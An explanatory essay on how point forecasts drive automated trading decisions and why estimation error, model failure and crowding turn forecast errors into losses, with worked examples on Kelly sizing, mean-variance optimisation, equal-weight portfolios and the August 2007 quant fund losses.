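# Point forecasts in automated trading and the case for measuring their uncertainty

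## From a forecast to a trade

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell financial assets according to fixed rules. Many of these programs use a forecasting model, a statistical procedure fitted to past data, to predict an asset's return over the next hour, day or month from current information about it. Other rules then turn the prediction into an order.

Often the prediction is a point forecast, a single value such as a return of 0.3% next week, with no statement of how wrong it may be. A predictive distribution instead gives a probability to each possible outcome, including a loss. Sanderink (2026), in *When Alpha Breaks*, writes that people often deploy stock-picking models "as if point predictions were sufficient". In *AI Trading* (2026), a test of language models as stock traders, a buy signal put 100% of the available capital into the stock at the next day's opening price,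 so a marginal signal and a strong one led to the same order.

### One trade from start to finish

Suppose a program has $100,000 of capital and trades a single stock priced at $50. Its inputs might be past prices, trading volumes and company accounts; some firms add satellite images or weather forecasts. The model uses these inputs to predict a return of 0.3% for the coming week. A return is the change in value as a share of the starting value, so a rise from $50 to $51 is a return of 2%. The excess return is the return minus the interest on safe cash. If cash pays 0.1% over the week, a 2% return is an excess return of 1.9%.

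The program must now choose a position size, the amount held as a fraction of capital. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (Edén Wallberg and Karolin, 2026) treats this choice as an optimisation problem, maximising return minus risk minus cost within limits on what the investor may trade. The return term comes from the forecast, which the industry calls alpha. The risk term comes from a separate model of how much each asset moves and how the assets move together. Suppose the resulting position size is 0.5, so the program buys 1,000 shares for $50,000.

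A position size above 1 requires borrowed money, which is called leverage. In *Leveraged Investing Strategies*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives the example of an investor who buys a $50 share with $25 of cash and a $25 loan, a position size of 2. If the share rises to $75, the investor doubles the $25, minus interest on the loan. If it falls to $15, the investor loses the whole $25 and still owes $10 plus interest.

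A program that predicts a fall can take a short position by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later. In an example from the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales*, a trader who shorts a share at $60 gains $20 if the price falls to $40 and loses $20 if it rises to $80. A short seller's potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising, while a buyer without leverage can lose only the amount invested.

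Trading also costs money. At any moment there is a bid, the most a buyer will pay, and an ask, the least a seller will accept. With a bid of $49.98 and an ask of $50.02, the program pays 2 cents a share above the midpoint when it buys and receives 2 cents below it when it sells, a total cost of $40 for 1,000 shares. The forecast implies a gain of 0.3% of $50,000, or $150, which leaves $110 after costs.

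That $110 is an average, and few weeks will come close to it. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, the usual measure of how widely they scatter. If this stock has a weekly volatility of 4%, the position typically gains or loses around $2,000 in a week, thirteen times the predicted gain. If returns follow a bell curve, the stock falls in about 47 weeks out of 100 even when its true average return is exactly the 0.3% the model predicted.

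A trader can therefore learn almost nothing about the model from one week, and investors judge a strategy over years. The standard measure is the Sharpe ratio, which CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* defines as the average return minus the average risk-free return, divided by the standard deviation of the portfolio's returns. If a portfolio earns 8% a year with a standard deviation of 12%, and cash earns 2%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. Investors feel drawdown, the fall from the previous peak, more directly. A portfolio that goes from $120 to $90 has a drawdown of 25%.

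For a sense of scale, Edén Wallberg and Karolin report that SPY, a fund that tracks the 500 largest listed US companies, returned an average of 10% a year between 2005 and 2025. Its volatility was 19%, its Sharpe ratio was 0.45 and its worst drawdown, in the 2008 financial crisis, was 55%. A mix of 60% SPY and 40% US bonds returned 8% a year, but its volatility was 11%, its worst drawdown was 36% and its Sharpe ratio was slightly better at 0.51.

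Most published results for trading models come from simulations on historical data, which overstate a model's performance if the model was fitted to the same data it is tested on. A walk-forward test guards against this by using only earlier data for each forecast. For example, a researcher fits the model on 2010 to 2015 and forecasts 2016, then refits it on 2010 to 2016 and forecasts 2017, and so on. *Financial Machine Learning* (Kelly and Xiu, 2023) describes this recursive design and a common variation that drops the oldest data at each step. It recommends the variation when a researcher suspects that the market's behaviour has changed.

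### Ranking many stocks on one day

The program above forecasts one asset over time. Much of the research instead compares many stocks with one another on each day, which the literature calls a cross-sectional comparison. Kelly and Xiu give the practical reason that the whole market's monthly returns provide only a few hundred observations, while a panel of individual stocks can multiply that number by several thousand. The extra observations are partly redundant, however, because stocks tend to move together.

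*EvoQuantLab* (2026) describes a typical system. Each day, a model built from many small decision trees predicts how the stocks in an index will rank by next-day return. At the close of trading, the system converts these predictions into a portfolio with equal dollar amounts long and short. It earns the difference between the returns of the stocks it holds and those it has sold short.

The measure of success for such a model is RankIC, the rank correlation between its scores and the later returns. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering, 0 no relation, and −1 an ordering exactly upside down. Here is a made-up day with five stocks:

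| Stock | Score | Rank by score | Later return | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2% | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5% | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | −2.0% | 5 |
| D | −0.4 | 4 | 0.8% | 2 |
| E | −0.7 | 5 | −0.6% | 4 |

The differences between the two ranks are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 14. With *n* stocks and no ties, RankIC is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. A trader who bought A and shorted an equal value of E earned 0.8% of that value, before costs. If every stock's return had been 3 percentage points lower that day, the RankIC and the 0.8% would not have changed.

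Researchers average RankIC over many days, and even small values can be profitable. In *When Alpha Breaks*, Sanderink tests a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks linked to artificial intelligence. Its mean RankIC for returns over the next 20 trading days was 0.072 between 2016 and 2023, and the simulated portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. However, *Vector-Quantized Discrete Latent Factors Meet Financial Priors* (2026), which also evaluates a ranking model by RankIC, treats the output as a ranking score "rather than a calibrated return forecast". Stock A's score of 0.9 does not mean an expected return of 0.9%, so any rule for position size that needs an expected return cannot use the score directly.

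### Three ways for a forecast to miss

Suppose the single-stock program buys its 1,000 shares on a forecast of 0.3%, and the week brings −2%. Kelly and Xiu write any excess return as an expected part plus an unpredictable remainder. Call the true expected return *m*, the realised return *R* and the program's forecast *f*. The miss then splits in two:

*R* − *f* = (*R* − *m*) + (*m* − *f*)

Perhaps the forecast was right in that *m* really was 0.3%, and a large customer went bankrupt on Wednesday. The first bracket then accounts for the whole miss. Volatility describes the usual size of that bracket, and using the same information better would not have made it smaller.

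Or *m* was only 0.1%, and the model forecast 0.3% because it had learned from a short and noisy record. This error comes from estimation uncertainty, which is how far the forecast expected return may lie from the true one because data are limited. The week's loss was still mostly bad luck, but the trade was poor from the start, with an expected profit after costs of $10 instead of $110. More data would reduce this uncertainty, but slowly. The average of 100 weekly returns with a volatility of 4% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points (4 divided by the square root of 100), which is larger than the 0.3% forecast.

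The remaining possibility is that the relation behind the forecast has ended. Suppose the model learned that this stock tends to recover after a bad week, but other traders noticed too and now buy earlier, so no recovery is left by the time the program trades. The true *m* is then zero, and the program loses $40 in costs on an average trade. This is model failure, in which a learned relation between inputs and returns no longer holds. More of the old data would make matters worse, because it would make the estimate of the old pattern look more precise. Kelly and Xiu list this kind of decay among the chief difficulties of machine learning in finance, along with weak signals and small samples.

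A single return of −2% fits all of these explanations, and a program that receives only the 0.3% forecast places the same order in every case.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) calls uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness that no further information removes, and epistemic when it comes from ignorance that information could reduce. The uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric. Someone who speaks no Swahili also has a fifty-fifty chance of guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would settle it. In trading, volatility is aleatoric and estimation uncertainty is epistemic.

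The boundary between volatility and estimation uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even the coin toss stops being purely random for someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, suppose an airline's shares drop the morning after a jump in the oil price. The drop is noise to a model that receives only the airline's own past prices. If the model also receives the overnight oil price, part of the drop becomes predictable, but the model must now estimate from limited data how strongly the airline responds to oil, so some volatility has become estimation uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* (Zhao, Sun and Xu, 2026) therefore defines both terms relative to a stated set of information and assumptions.

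The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are also used more loosely than their definitions suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that researchers use each word for several different mathematical quantities, which need not agree. The paper proposes starting from the decision and the loss it can cause, and deriving the measure of uncertainty from them. This suits trading well, where the decision is a position and the loss is in dollars.

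Model failure does not fit neatly into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Some authors classify it as epistemic because it is a kind of ignorance, but the usual methods for estimating ignorance assume that the process under study does not change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the coin again to explain the difficulty. One can estimate the coin's bias from a run of tosses and put a confidence interval around it, but if somebody may swap the coin between tosses, the interval no longer describes the next toss. It is therefore safer to separate model failure from ordinary estimation uncertainty, whatever label one prefers.

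### Volatile spells and regime changes

A regime change is a lasting change in how returns behave or in how they relate to a model's inputs. A model can fail in a calm market and keep working through wild price swings, so a regime change need not look like the crisis people often picture.

The single-stock program shows why the difference matters. In a volatile spell, weekly volatility might double to 8% while the expected return stays at 0.3%. An ordinary bad week then costs $4,000 instead of $2,000. Halving the position brings that loss back to $2,000, and the program still makes money on average. If instead volatility stays at 4% but the relation has reversed, so that the expected return is −0.3%, the program loses an average of $190 a week after costs. Halving the position reduces that to $95, but the program still loses money on average. A control based on volatility would not have halved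 the position, because volatility did not change.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), which studies the same ranking model of AI-related stocks, contains examples close to both cases. At a horizon of 90 trading days, the model's mean RankIC fell to about −0.07 in 2021, when small investors drove up meme stocks, and to about zero in 2024, during a rally in AI shares. Sanderink reports that volatility did not reflect either collapse. Yet the strategy was profitable in three periods when the VIX (an index of the US stock market volatility implied by option prices) was high, one in 2019 and two in 2023.

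These simulations of one model on one group of stocks show that high volatility and model failure can occur separately, but not how often they do. A fall in RankIC also does not necessarily lead to losses. In the 14 months from January 2024, the model's mean 20-day RankIC fell to 0.010, but *When Alpha Breaks* still reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.3 for the simulated portfolio, which returned 64% in one month. Luck could account for much of that performance over such a short period.

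Sanderink concludes that noise calls for smaller positions, while uncertainty in the model itself calls for abstention (holding no position). If that is right, a trader needs to know both the kind and the amount of uncertainty. Even a good measurement adds no profit unless it changes an order. Zhao and colleagues use the term "decision value" for whether acting on a measurement improves the action after costs and constraints. Of the 24 quantitative studies in their review, six dealt mainly with predictive distributions and similar statistical measures, and all six concerned forecasting or risk rather than trading decisions. The remaining question is when knowing the uncertainty improves the trade.

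## How errors in a point forecast become losses

The value of knowing a forecast's uncertainty depends on how much money a trader loses when the forecast is wrong. In finance, even a good forecast leaves most of the variation in its target unexplained.

### How little return forecasts explain

Researchers grade return forecasts by their out-of-sample R². This is the percentage by which a forecast's squared error, on data the model has not seen, is lower than that of a simple benchmark, such as always predicting zero or the past average. A perfect forecast scores 100%, one that only matches the benchmark scores 0%, and a worse one scores below zero.

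*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) is the reference point for forecasting individual stocks. Gu, Kelly and Xiu predicted the monthly returns of almost 30,000 US stocks, and their best neural network reached an R² of about 0.4% between 1987 and 2016. If a stock typically moves 10% in a month, that R² reduces the typical forecast error from 10% to 9.98%.

Later figures are no higher. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, studied the same setting with somewhat different networks and data up to 2021. Their nine methods scored between 0.07% and 0.33%, and the three-layer network, the best design in the original study, scored 0.16%.

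Such small numbers can still be worth money when a trader uses the forecasts across thousands of stocks. In the same tests, a portfolio that bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted those with the lowest had a Sharpe ratio of 2.2 with the best method, before trading costs. With the two deepest networks, the ratios were 0.1 and zero. When Barendse and Cheng used the forecasts to vary a single position in the S&P 500 index, the best of the nine strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 0.613, compared with 0.608 for holding the index. None of the nine significantly beat a passive benchmark.

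Forecasts of the whole market generally have a poor record. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) re-examined 46 variables that academic papers had proposed for predicting the equity premium, the stock market's excess return. They extended the data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the 29 newer variables were no longer statistically significant even in-sample, that is, on the data used to fit the relation. Half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample.

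The test reused the original researchers' data and added only a few years, so it was not especially harsh. Even so, only five of the 46 variables still predicted returns significantly, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*, which summarises an earlier version of the study with data to 2020. None of the five significantly beat buying and holding the market. Half of the 46 variables lost money under the simplest rule, which only chose between a long and a short position.

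A good fit to past data was a poor guide to how well a predictor would forecast the equity premium. In the table accompanying Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, a predictor that Kelly and Pruitt published in 2013 has an in-sample R² of 3.8% and an out-of-sample R² of −2.2%. The most striking success is a measure of aggressive corporate accounting, which has an out-of-sample R² of 16.7% on annual data, but most of its investment performance came from the crash of 2000 to 2002, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

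In *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, Guo and Wachter (2026) defend the predictors by building portfolios that use them without forecasting returns. Each portfolio raises or lowers its exposure to the market depending on how far a predictor is above or below its past average. Past data determine the direction of the trade, and a fixed volatility target determines its size. On average across the same 46 predictors, the portfolios earned a significantly positive alpha, meaning a return beyond what their market exposure would explain.

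Guo and Wachter explain the disagreement with a simple model of returns, in which the expected out-of-sample R² equals the true R² minus 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of months used for estimation. With 500 months, the amount subtracted is 0.20%, which is more than the true R² of a typical predictor, which they put at about 0.14%. A predictor with a real relation to returns would therefore usually produce worse forecasts than the past average. The two sides disagree about whether the predictors contain information, but both sides' results show that a trader who treated the forecast returns as accurate did badly.

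### What an oversized position costs

The size of a forecast matters so much because volatility alone reduces growth. Gains and losses multiply, so an asset that gains 20% one year and loses 20% the next turns $100 into $120 and then $96. Its average return is zero, but it loses about 2% a year.

The general formula takes a few lines. Let *f* now stand for the position size (not the forecast, as it did earlier), *R* for the asset's excess return in one short period, μ for its true average and σ for its volatility. Leaving aside the interest on cash, each period multiplies capital by 1 + *fR*. The long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of that factor, and for small *x* the logarithm of 1 + *x* is close to *x* − *x*²/2. The average of *fR* is *f*μ. The average of (*fR*)² is close to *f*²σ², because over a short period μ² is tiny next to σ². Hence

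*g*(*f*) = *f*μ − *f*²σ²/2

Doubling the position doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Growth peaks where the slope μ − *f*σ² is zero, which gives

*f*\* = μ/σ²

This is the Kelly fraction, the position size that maximises the long-run growth rate of capital. Suppose the true excess return is 4% a year and volatility is 20%. Then *f*\* is 0.04/0.04 = 1, so the investor should put all capital into the asset and borrow nothing, and capital grows 2% a year faster than cash. An investor who does not know the 4% has to put an estimate into the formula:

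| Estimated excess return | Position size | True growth above cash, per year |
|---|---|---|
| −4% | −1 | −6.0% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 4% (correct) | 1 | 2.0% |
| 6% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 8% | 2 | 0.0% |
| 12% | 3 | −6.0% |

An estimate of 8% wipes out the benefit of a good asset, and an estimate of 12% turns it into a loss of 6% a year. In every row with a positive estimate, the investor was right that the asset would beat cash. If anything, the bottom rows make large positions look better than they are, because the approximation holds only for small returns. With a position size of 3, an investor loses all their capital if the asset's price suddenly falls by one third.

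The same thing can happen to the single-stock program described earlier, which forecast a return of 0.3% for a week in which the true expected return was 0.1% and volatility was 4%. If it used the Kelly formula, it would buy stock worth 1.9 times its capital, instead of the 0.6 times that the true expected return would give. Each trade would still make money on average before costs, but capital would shrink by about 0.09% a week, or 5% a year.

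Suppose the investor estimates μ as the average excess return over the past *T* years. The standard error of that average is σ/√*T*. For ten years, this is 20%/√10, or 6.3 percentage points, while the true value of μ is 4%. The estimate has about a one in four chance of being above 8% and about the same chance of being below zero, in which case the investor shorts an asset that beats cash. In slightly more than half of all cases, then, capital grows more slowly than it would in cash.

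The average cost has a simple form. Substituting an estimate *m̂* for μ in the Kelly formula lowers growth by

(*m̂* − μ)²/(2σ²)

compared with the best possible rate. The average squared error of the estimate is σ²/*T*. Volatility cancels, and the average cost is 1/(2*T*) a year. Ten years of data cost 5% a year, so the 2% growth of a perfectly informed investor becomes −3%. The 1/*t* penalty that Guo and Wachter derive for the R² has the same origin, since growth from timing the market is roughly half the R² of the forecasts.

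In this example the investor needs 25 years of data just to match cash. More frequent observations would hardly help, because the average log return over ten years depends only on the first and last prices. Volatility is far easier to estimate. If it stays constant at 20%, one year of daily returns determines it to within about 0.9 percentage points, but determines the average return only to within 20 percentage points. Even 25 years of data is enough only if the expected return does not change during that time.

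A smaller position would lower the cost of estimation error, and how much smaller it should be is a separate calculation.

### How an optimiser enlarges the errors

The standard way to weigh return against risk across several assets is mean-variance optimisation, which measures risk by the variance of the whole portfolio. The Kelly formula is the one-asset case, and for several assets it becomes **w** = Σ⁻¹**μ**. Here **w** lists the position sizes, **μ** lists the expected excess returns, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each asset varies and how the assets move together.

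For example, two similar bank stocks, A and B, might each have a true expected excess return of 5% a year and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. The program uses the exact volatilities and correlation, but estimates the returns at 6% for A and 4% for B.

| | With the true returns | With the estimated returns |
|---|---|---|
| Position in A | 0.64 | 5.6 |
| Position in B | 0.64 | −4.4 |
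| Growth the program expects | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| Growth it gets | 3.2% | −1.8% |

An error of one percentage point in each forecast has produced a long position of more than five times capital in one bank and a short position of more than four times capital in the other. The program's forecasts also make the bad portfolio look much better than the good one.

The extreme positions come from the estimated difference between the two stocks' returns. Because A and B nearly always move together, a portfolio that holds A and shorts an equal amount of B has a volatility of only 6.3%. Its estimated gain of 2% a year is so high relative to this risk that the optimiser adds 5 of A and −5 of B to the sensible 0.64 of each. The true gain is zero. If the stocks were uncorrelated, the same errors would cost 0.25% a year instead of 5%. Errors of this size are not unusual. After ten years of data, the standard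 error of the difference between the two average returns is 2 percentage points, the same as the error in the example.

In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Michaud called mean-variance optimisation an "error-maximiser", as *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) recounts. An optimiser selects the assets that look best relative to their risk, and these tend to be the ones whose returns the program has overestimated. Errors in expected returns cost an investor with moderate risk aversion roughly ten times as much as comparable errors in variances, according to *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026), which draws on work by Chopra and Ziemba from 1993.

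An investor who ignored the forecasts and put half the capital into each bank would have earned about 3% a year, almost the optimum. This is the 1/*N* rule, which splits capital equally between *N* assets and needs no estimates.

### Can optimised portfolios beat equal weights?

The 1/*N* rule also does well on real data. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared it across seven datasets with 14 models, including plain mean-variance optimisation and several extensions designed to reduce estimation error. None was consistently better than 1/*N* in Sharpe ratio, turnover (the amount of trading) or certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio).

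They also calculated how much data optimisation would need to outperform an equally weighted portfolio. With values typical of US shares, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. The growth formula explains why the requirement doubles. With *N* assets, *T* years of data and a known covariance matrix, using estimated returns reduces annual growth by *N*/(2*T*) on average, so twice as many assets need twice as many years of data to keep the loss the same.

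Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. For example, on the dataset of ten US industry portfolios and the overall market, the mean-variance portfolio chosen with hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.55. When they estimated the portfolio each month from the previous ten years, its Sharpe ratio was 0.06 after trading costs, against 0.22 for 1/*N*. Its average monthly turnover was 154 times the value of the portfolio, while the 1/*N* rule traded about 2% of its value.

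Using all earlier data instead of only the last ten years raised the industry portfolio's Sharpe ratio to 0.39, well above that of the 1/*N* portfolio. One would expect this increase if estimation error had caused the poor result.

Overall, optimisation did better than in the original 2009 study. Gelmini and Uberti counted 19 cases in which a strategy had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/*N*, up from five, and they suspect higher volatility in recent decades is the reason. With 72 comparisons at a 10% significance level, about seven such cases would appear by luck even if no strategy truly differed from 1/*N*. No strategy won on every dataset.

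The main objection to the 2009 study concerns the target return of its optimised portfolios. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, blame the result largely on a research design that favours portfolios with high estimation risk. García-Álvarez and Luger (2011), in *Dynamic Correlations, Estimation Risk, and Portfolio Management during the Financial Crisis*, explain the argument from an earlier version of that paper. The optimised portfolios had a much higher target return than the expected return of 1/*N*, which magnified every error and led to excessive trading. When Kirby and Ostdiek set the target to match the expected return of 1/*N*, mean-variance portfolios beat 1/*N* on most of the datasets, but the advantage did not reliably survive trading costs.

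García-Álvarez and Luger adopted the same lower target when they tested daily trading in funds for five countries' stock markets through the 2008 crisis. Their models significantly reduced the portfolio's variance but did not significantly improve its Sharpe ratio. That fits the fact that a trader can learn volatilities faster than expected returns.

Other responses use less of the estimated information. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) favours rules that use each asset's volatility but ignore correlations. For the two banks, such a rule would give positions of 1.5 and 1.0 and earn 0.3% a year. That is far better than −1.8% but still much worse than equal weights, and the rule doesn't account for the two positions being nearly the same bet.

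*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to average several forecasts of the US equity premium, which is mathematically the same problem as finding the portfolio with the lowest variance. Equal weights are optimal exactly when every row of the covariance matrix of forecast errors has the same sum, so that no forecast adds more to the total error than another. The paper's method measures how close the data come to this condition and blends equal and optimised weights accordingly.

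At a one-month horizon, forecasts that used either equal or optimised weights alone were worse than the historical average. Blending the two gave a positive out-of-sample R², which reached 5.4% in the most favourable split of the data. At 12 and 24 months, a version of the optimised weights did best. The gains shrank when Feng and colleagues extended the predictors to December 2024, so the evidence for blending is encouraging but not settled.

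### Choosing the forecast that happened to look best

A forecast can also look good because someone selected it for its past results. Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent trading strategies over ten years, each with an annual volatility of 20% and no true excess return. Their measured average annual excess returns will scatter around zero with a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. On average, the best of the 100 will land about 2.5 standard errors above zero, with an apparent excess return of 16% a year and a Sharpe ratio of 0.8. A single strategy with no true excess return would do this well only about once in 160 tests, so the result will convince anyone who doesn't know about the other 99.

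A walk-forward test does not protect against this, because a researcher who runs 100 of them and keeps the best has chosen using the test results.

Position sizing turns this mistake into a large loss. For an apparent excess return of 16% and a volatility of 20%, the Kelly formula recommends a position of almost four times capital. Since the true excess return is zero, only the penalty term remains, and the growth rate is about −31% a year. An average strategy among the same 100, sized using its own ten-year record, would lose 5% a year.

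In real searches, however, the candidates overlap and some may contain a real signal. *The Devil in the Details* (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2025) examines "pockets of predictability", an idea from Farmer and colleagues that returns are mostly unpredictable but become predictable in short windows that a trader can recognise in time. The procedure involves nine choices that look minor, and combining the alternatives gives 19,440 versions of this one method.

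In the published version, one strategy had an alpha of 4.51% a year. Allowing for a time trend when identifying the windows, as an earlier paper by Farmer and colleagues did, reduced it to 1.65%. Pulling the forecasts towards the past average instead of zero reduced it to 1.05%. Most of the 19,440 versions did not forecast significantly better than the past average. A reader who sees only one version therefore knows little about the method, though this does not mean that anyone searched through thousands of versions to find a good one. Trading costs also mattered. Between 1990 and 2016, a cost of 0.05% was enough to reduce the strategies' Sharpe ratios to or below that of buying and holding the market.

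According to UCLA Anderson Review, Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu proposed one correction, which is to demand stronger evidence as the number of simulations grows. This requires an accurate count of the unsuccessful simulations, which published papers rarely provide.

Selection is easy to confuse with model failure, since both can make a strategy perform worse than expected once it trades real money. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites a 2016 study by McLean and Pontiff in which the returns to published stock-picking signals fell after the original sample ended, especially after publication. If a signal was found by luck, it should do worse in any new data, including data from before the original sample, whereas a real pattern should fade only after other traders learn to exploit it. Guo and Wachter made this comparison for their market predictors and found that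 alpha was about as large before the original samples as within them, but no longer significant after publication. At least for these predictors, competition from other traders seems a better explanation than luck.

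## What happened when trading models failed together

The loss calculations so far covered one trader's errors and ignored the effect of other traders on prices. In practice, many funds hold similar positions, which traders call crowding, and one fund's sales can cause losses for others. A large loss can come from a wrong forecast, borrowed money, crowding, or an operational error such as faulty software. Better estimates of forecast uncertainty would help with only some of these.

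### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds, which choose their trades with statistical models, suffered record losses. The press reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month. Most of the hardest-hit funds were market-neutral: they held long and short positions of equal value so that a general rise or fall in share prices would have little effect on them. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

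The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. With *N* stocks, the weight of stock *i* is

*w*ᵢ = −(*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ)/*N*

where *R*ᵢ is the stock's return on the previous day and *R*ₘ is the average return of all the stocks. The weights add up to zero, so the strategy is market-neutral. The implicit forecast is that yesterday's relative gains and losses will partly reverse.

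In 2006 the strategy earned an average of 0.15% a day before trading costs, with a daily standard deviation of 0.52%. Its returns in the crisis week were far outside that range:

| Day | Return at 2:1 leverage | Return at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

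Khandani and Lo count long and short positions together, so 2:1 leverage means $1 long and $1 short for each dollar of capital, and 8:1 means $4 of each. They consider 8:1 more realistic for the time. At 8:1, the strategy lost a quarter of its capital in three days.

Even at 2:1, the three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations. If daily returns followed a bell curve with the volatility of 2006, a loss that large would occur about once in 800 billion years, so the bell curve was clearly the wrong predictive distribution.

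Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to close a market-neutral portfolio quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losses on subprime mortgages. The fund sold the shares it owned and bought back the shares it had shorted, which moved prices against every other fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then reduced their own positions, by choice or because they had exceeded their lenders' limits, and this caused another round of losses on Thursday.

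The pattern of returns supports this account. The S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so a falling market did not cause the first losses. Losses were worst in some groups of mid-sized stocks, which such funds would likely prefer because the largest stocks offer them little profit and the smallest are hard to trade in bulk. Friday's rebound also suggests that hurried selling had moved prices, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect.

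The funds overlapped because their researchers had studied the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many of them used the same few commercial risk models.

Khandani and Lo (2011), in a follow-up study also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, conclude that funds were already reducing their positions in July. Their simulations point to a short burst of forced selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of the market until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market makers (traders who stand ready to buy and sell) temporarily withdrew capital, which left fewer buyers for what the funds still had to sell.

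Khandani and Lo inferred all of this from prices, without access to the funds' records, and called their 2007 hypotheses tentative. Still, a lasting breakdown of the forecasts seems unlikely to have caused that week's losses, because the simulated strategy's profits appeared to resume afterwards. Nothing in the account suggests an operational error. In the simulation, borrowing turned a 7% loss into a 25% loss, but outsiders cannot calculate its effect on any actual fund without knowing the fund's positions and loans.

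### Would a smaller position have helped?

The table below uses the simulated returns to give a rough estimate of how $100 would have changed from Monday morning, ignoring trading costs. Khandani and Lo's weekly total implies a gain of about 2% on Monday at 8:1 leverage.

| Leverage during the week | Capital on Thursday evening | Capital on Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 throughout | $94 | $99 |
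| 4:1 throughout | $88 | $98 |
| 8:1 throughout | $76 | $94 |
| 8:1, halved on Wednesday evening | $81 | $91 |
| 8:1, all positions closed on Wednesday evening | $86 | $86 |
| 8:1, all positions closed on Thursday evening | $76 | $76 |

Traders who began the week with less leverage did better both at the low point and at the end. Those who cut positions during the week lost less on Thursday but missed some or all of the rebound. Keeping their positions would have been better only in hindsight, and funds whose lenders demanded their money back could not do so.

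An estimate of uncertainty would therefore have been most useful before the crisis, as a reason to borrow less, but the strategy's own record gave no such reason. With the 2006 figures, the Kelly fraction is 0.0015/0.0052², or about 55, while 8:1 leverage corresponds to a position size of only 4. The standard error of the average daily return over one year is 0.03 percentage points, and even allowing for estimation uncertainty by subtracting two standard errors gives a Kelly fraction of about 31. A trader with a position size of 31 would have lost 36% on Tuesday and 88% of the remainder on Wednesday.

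Trading costs would lower these Kelly fractions considerably, because the strategy trades thousands of stocks every day. But neither the measured volatility nor the standard error reflected the danger that materialised in August.

### Why past errors do not reveal crowding

A model that estimates its uncertainty from its past errors can learn only from events in its data. If no large fund closed a similar portfolio during the period the data covers, the errors contain no information about what would happen if one did.

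Suppose ten funds each have $250 million of capital and hold the same portfolio, with $1 billion long and $1 billion short. Closing one of these portfolios in a day lowers the prices of its long positions by 0.5% and raises the prices of its short positions by the same amount. When one fund does this, each of the other nine loses $5 million on each side, or 4% of its capital in total. If lenders then make those nine funds close a quarter of their positions, their combined trades are 2.25 times as large as the first fund's. Prices on each side move by another 1.125%, which costs each fund up to another 9% of its original capital.

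Without borrowing, the initial loss would have been 1% of capital, and no lender would have forced anyone to sell. But there would have been no initial loss without the other funds. Borrowing and crowding each made the other more damaging, so it makes little sense to divide the damage between them.

Crowding can even make a model's past errors smaller. A strategy that buys yesterday's losers supports falling prices, and Khandani and Lo suggest that the growth of money in such strategies may partly explain why US stock prices had become less volatile. The daily standard deviation of their simulated strategy fell from 1.68% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2005. A program that sized its positions in inverse proportion to volatility would have more than tripled them over that period.

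The strategy's profits were shrinking too, from an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund would have needed to raise its leverage from 2:1 to almost 8:1 to keep its expected return at the 1998 level. The Kelly formula instead implies lower leverage, because the Kelly fraction fell by about a third between those years. A trader could have seen from the strategy's own record that the expected return had fallen and that borrowing more was a poor way to replace it.

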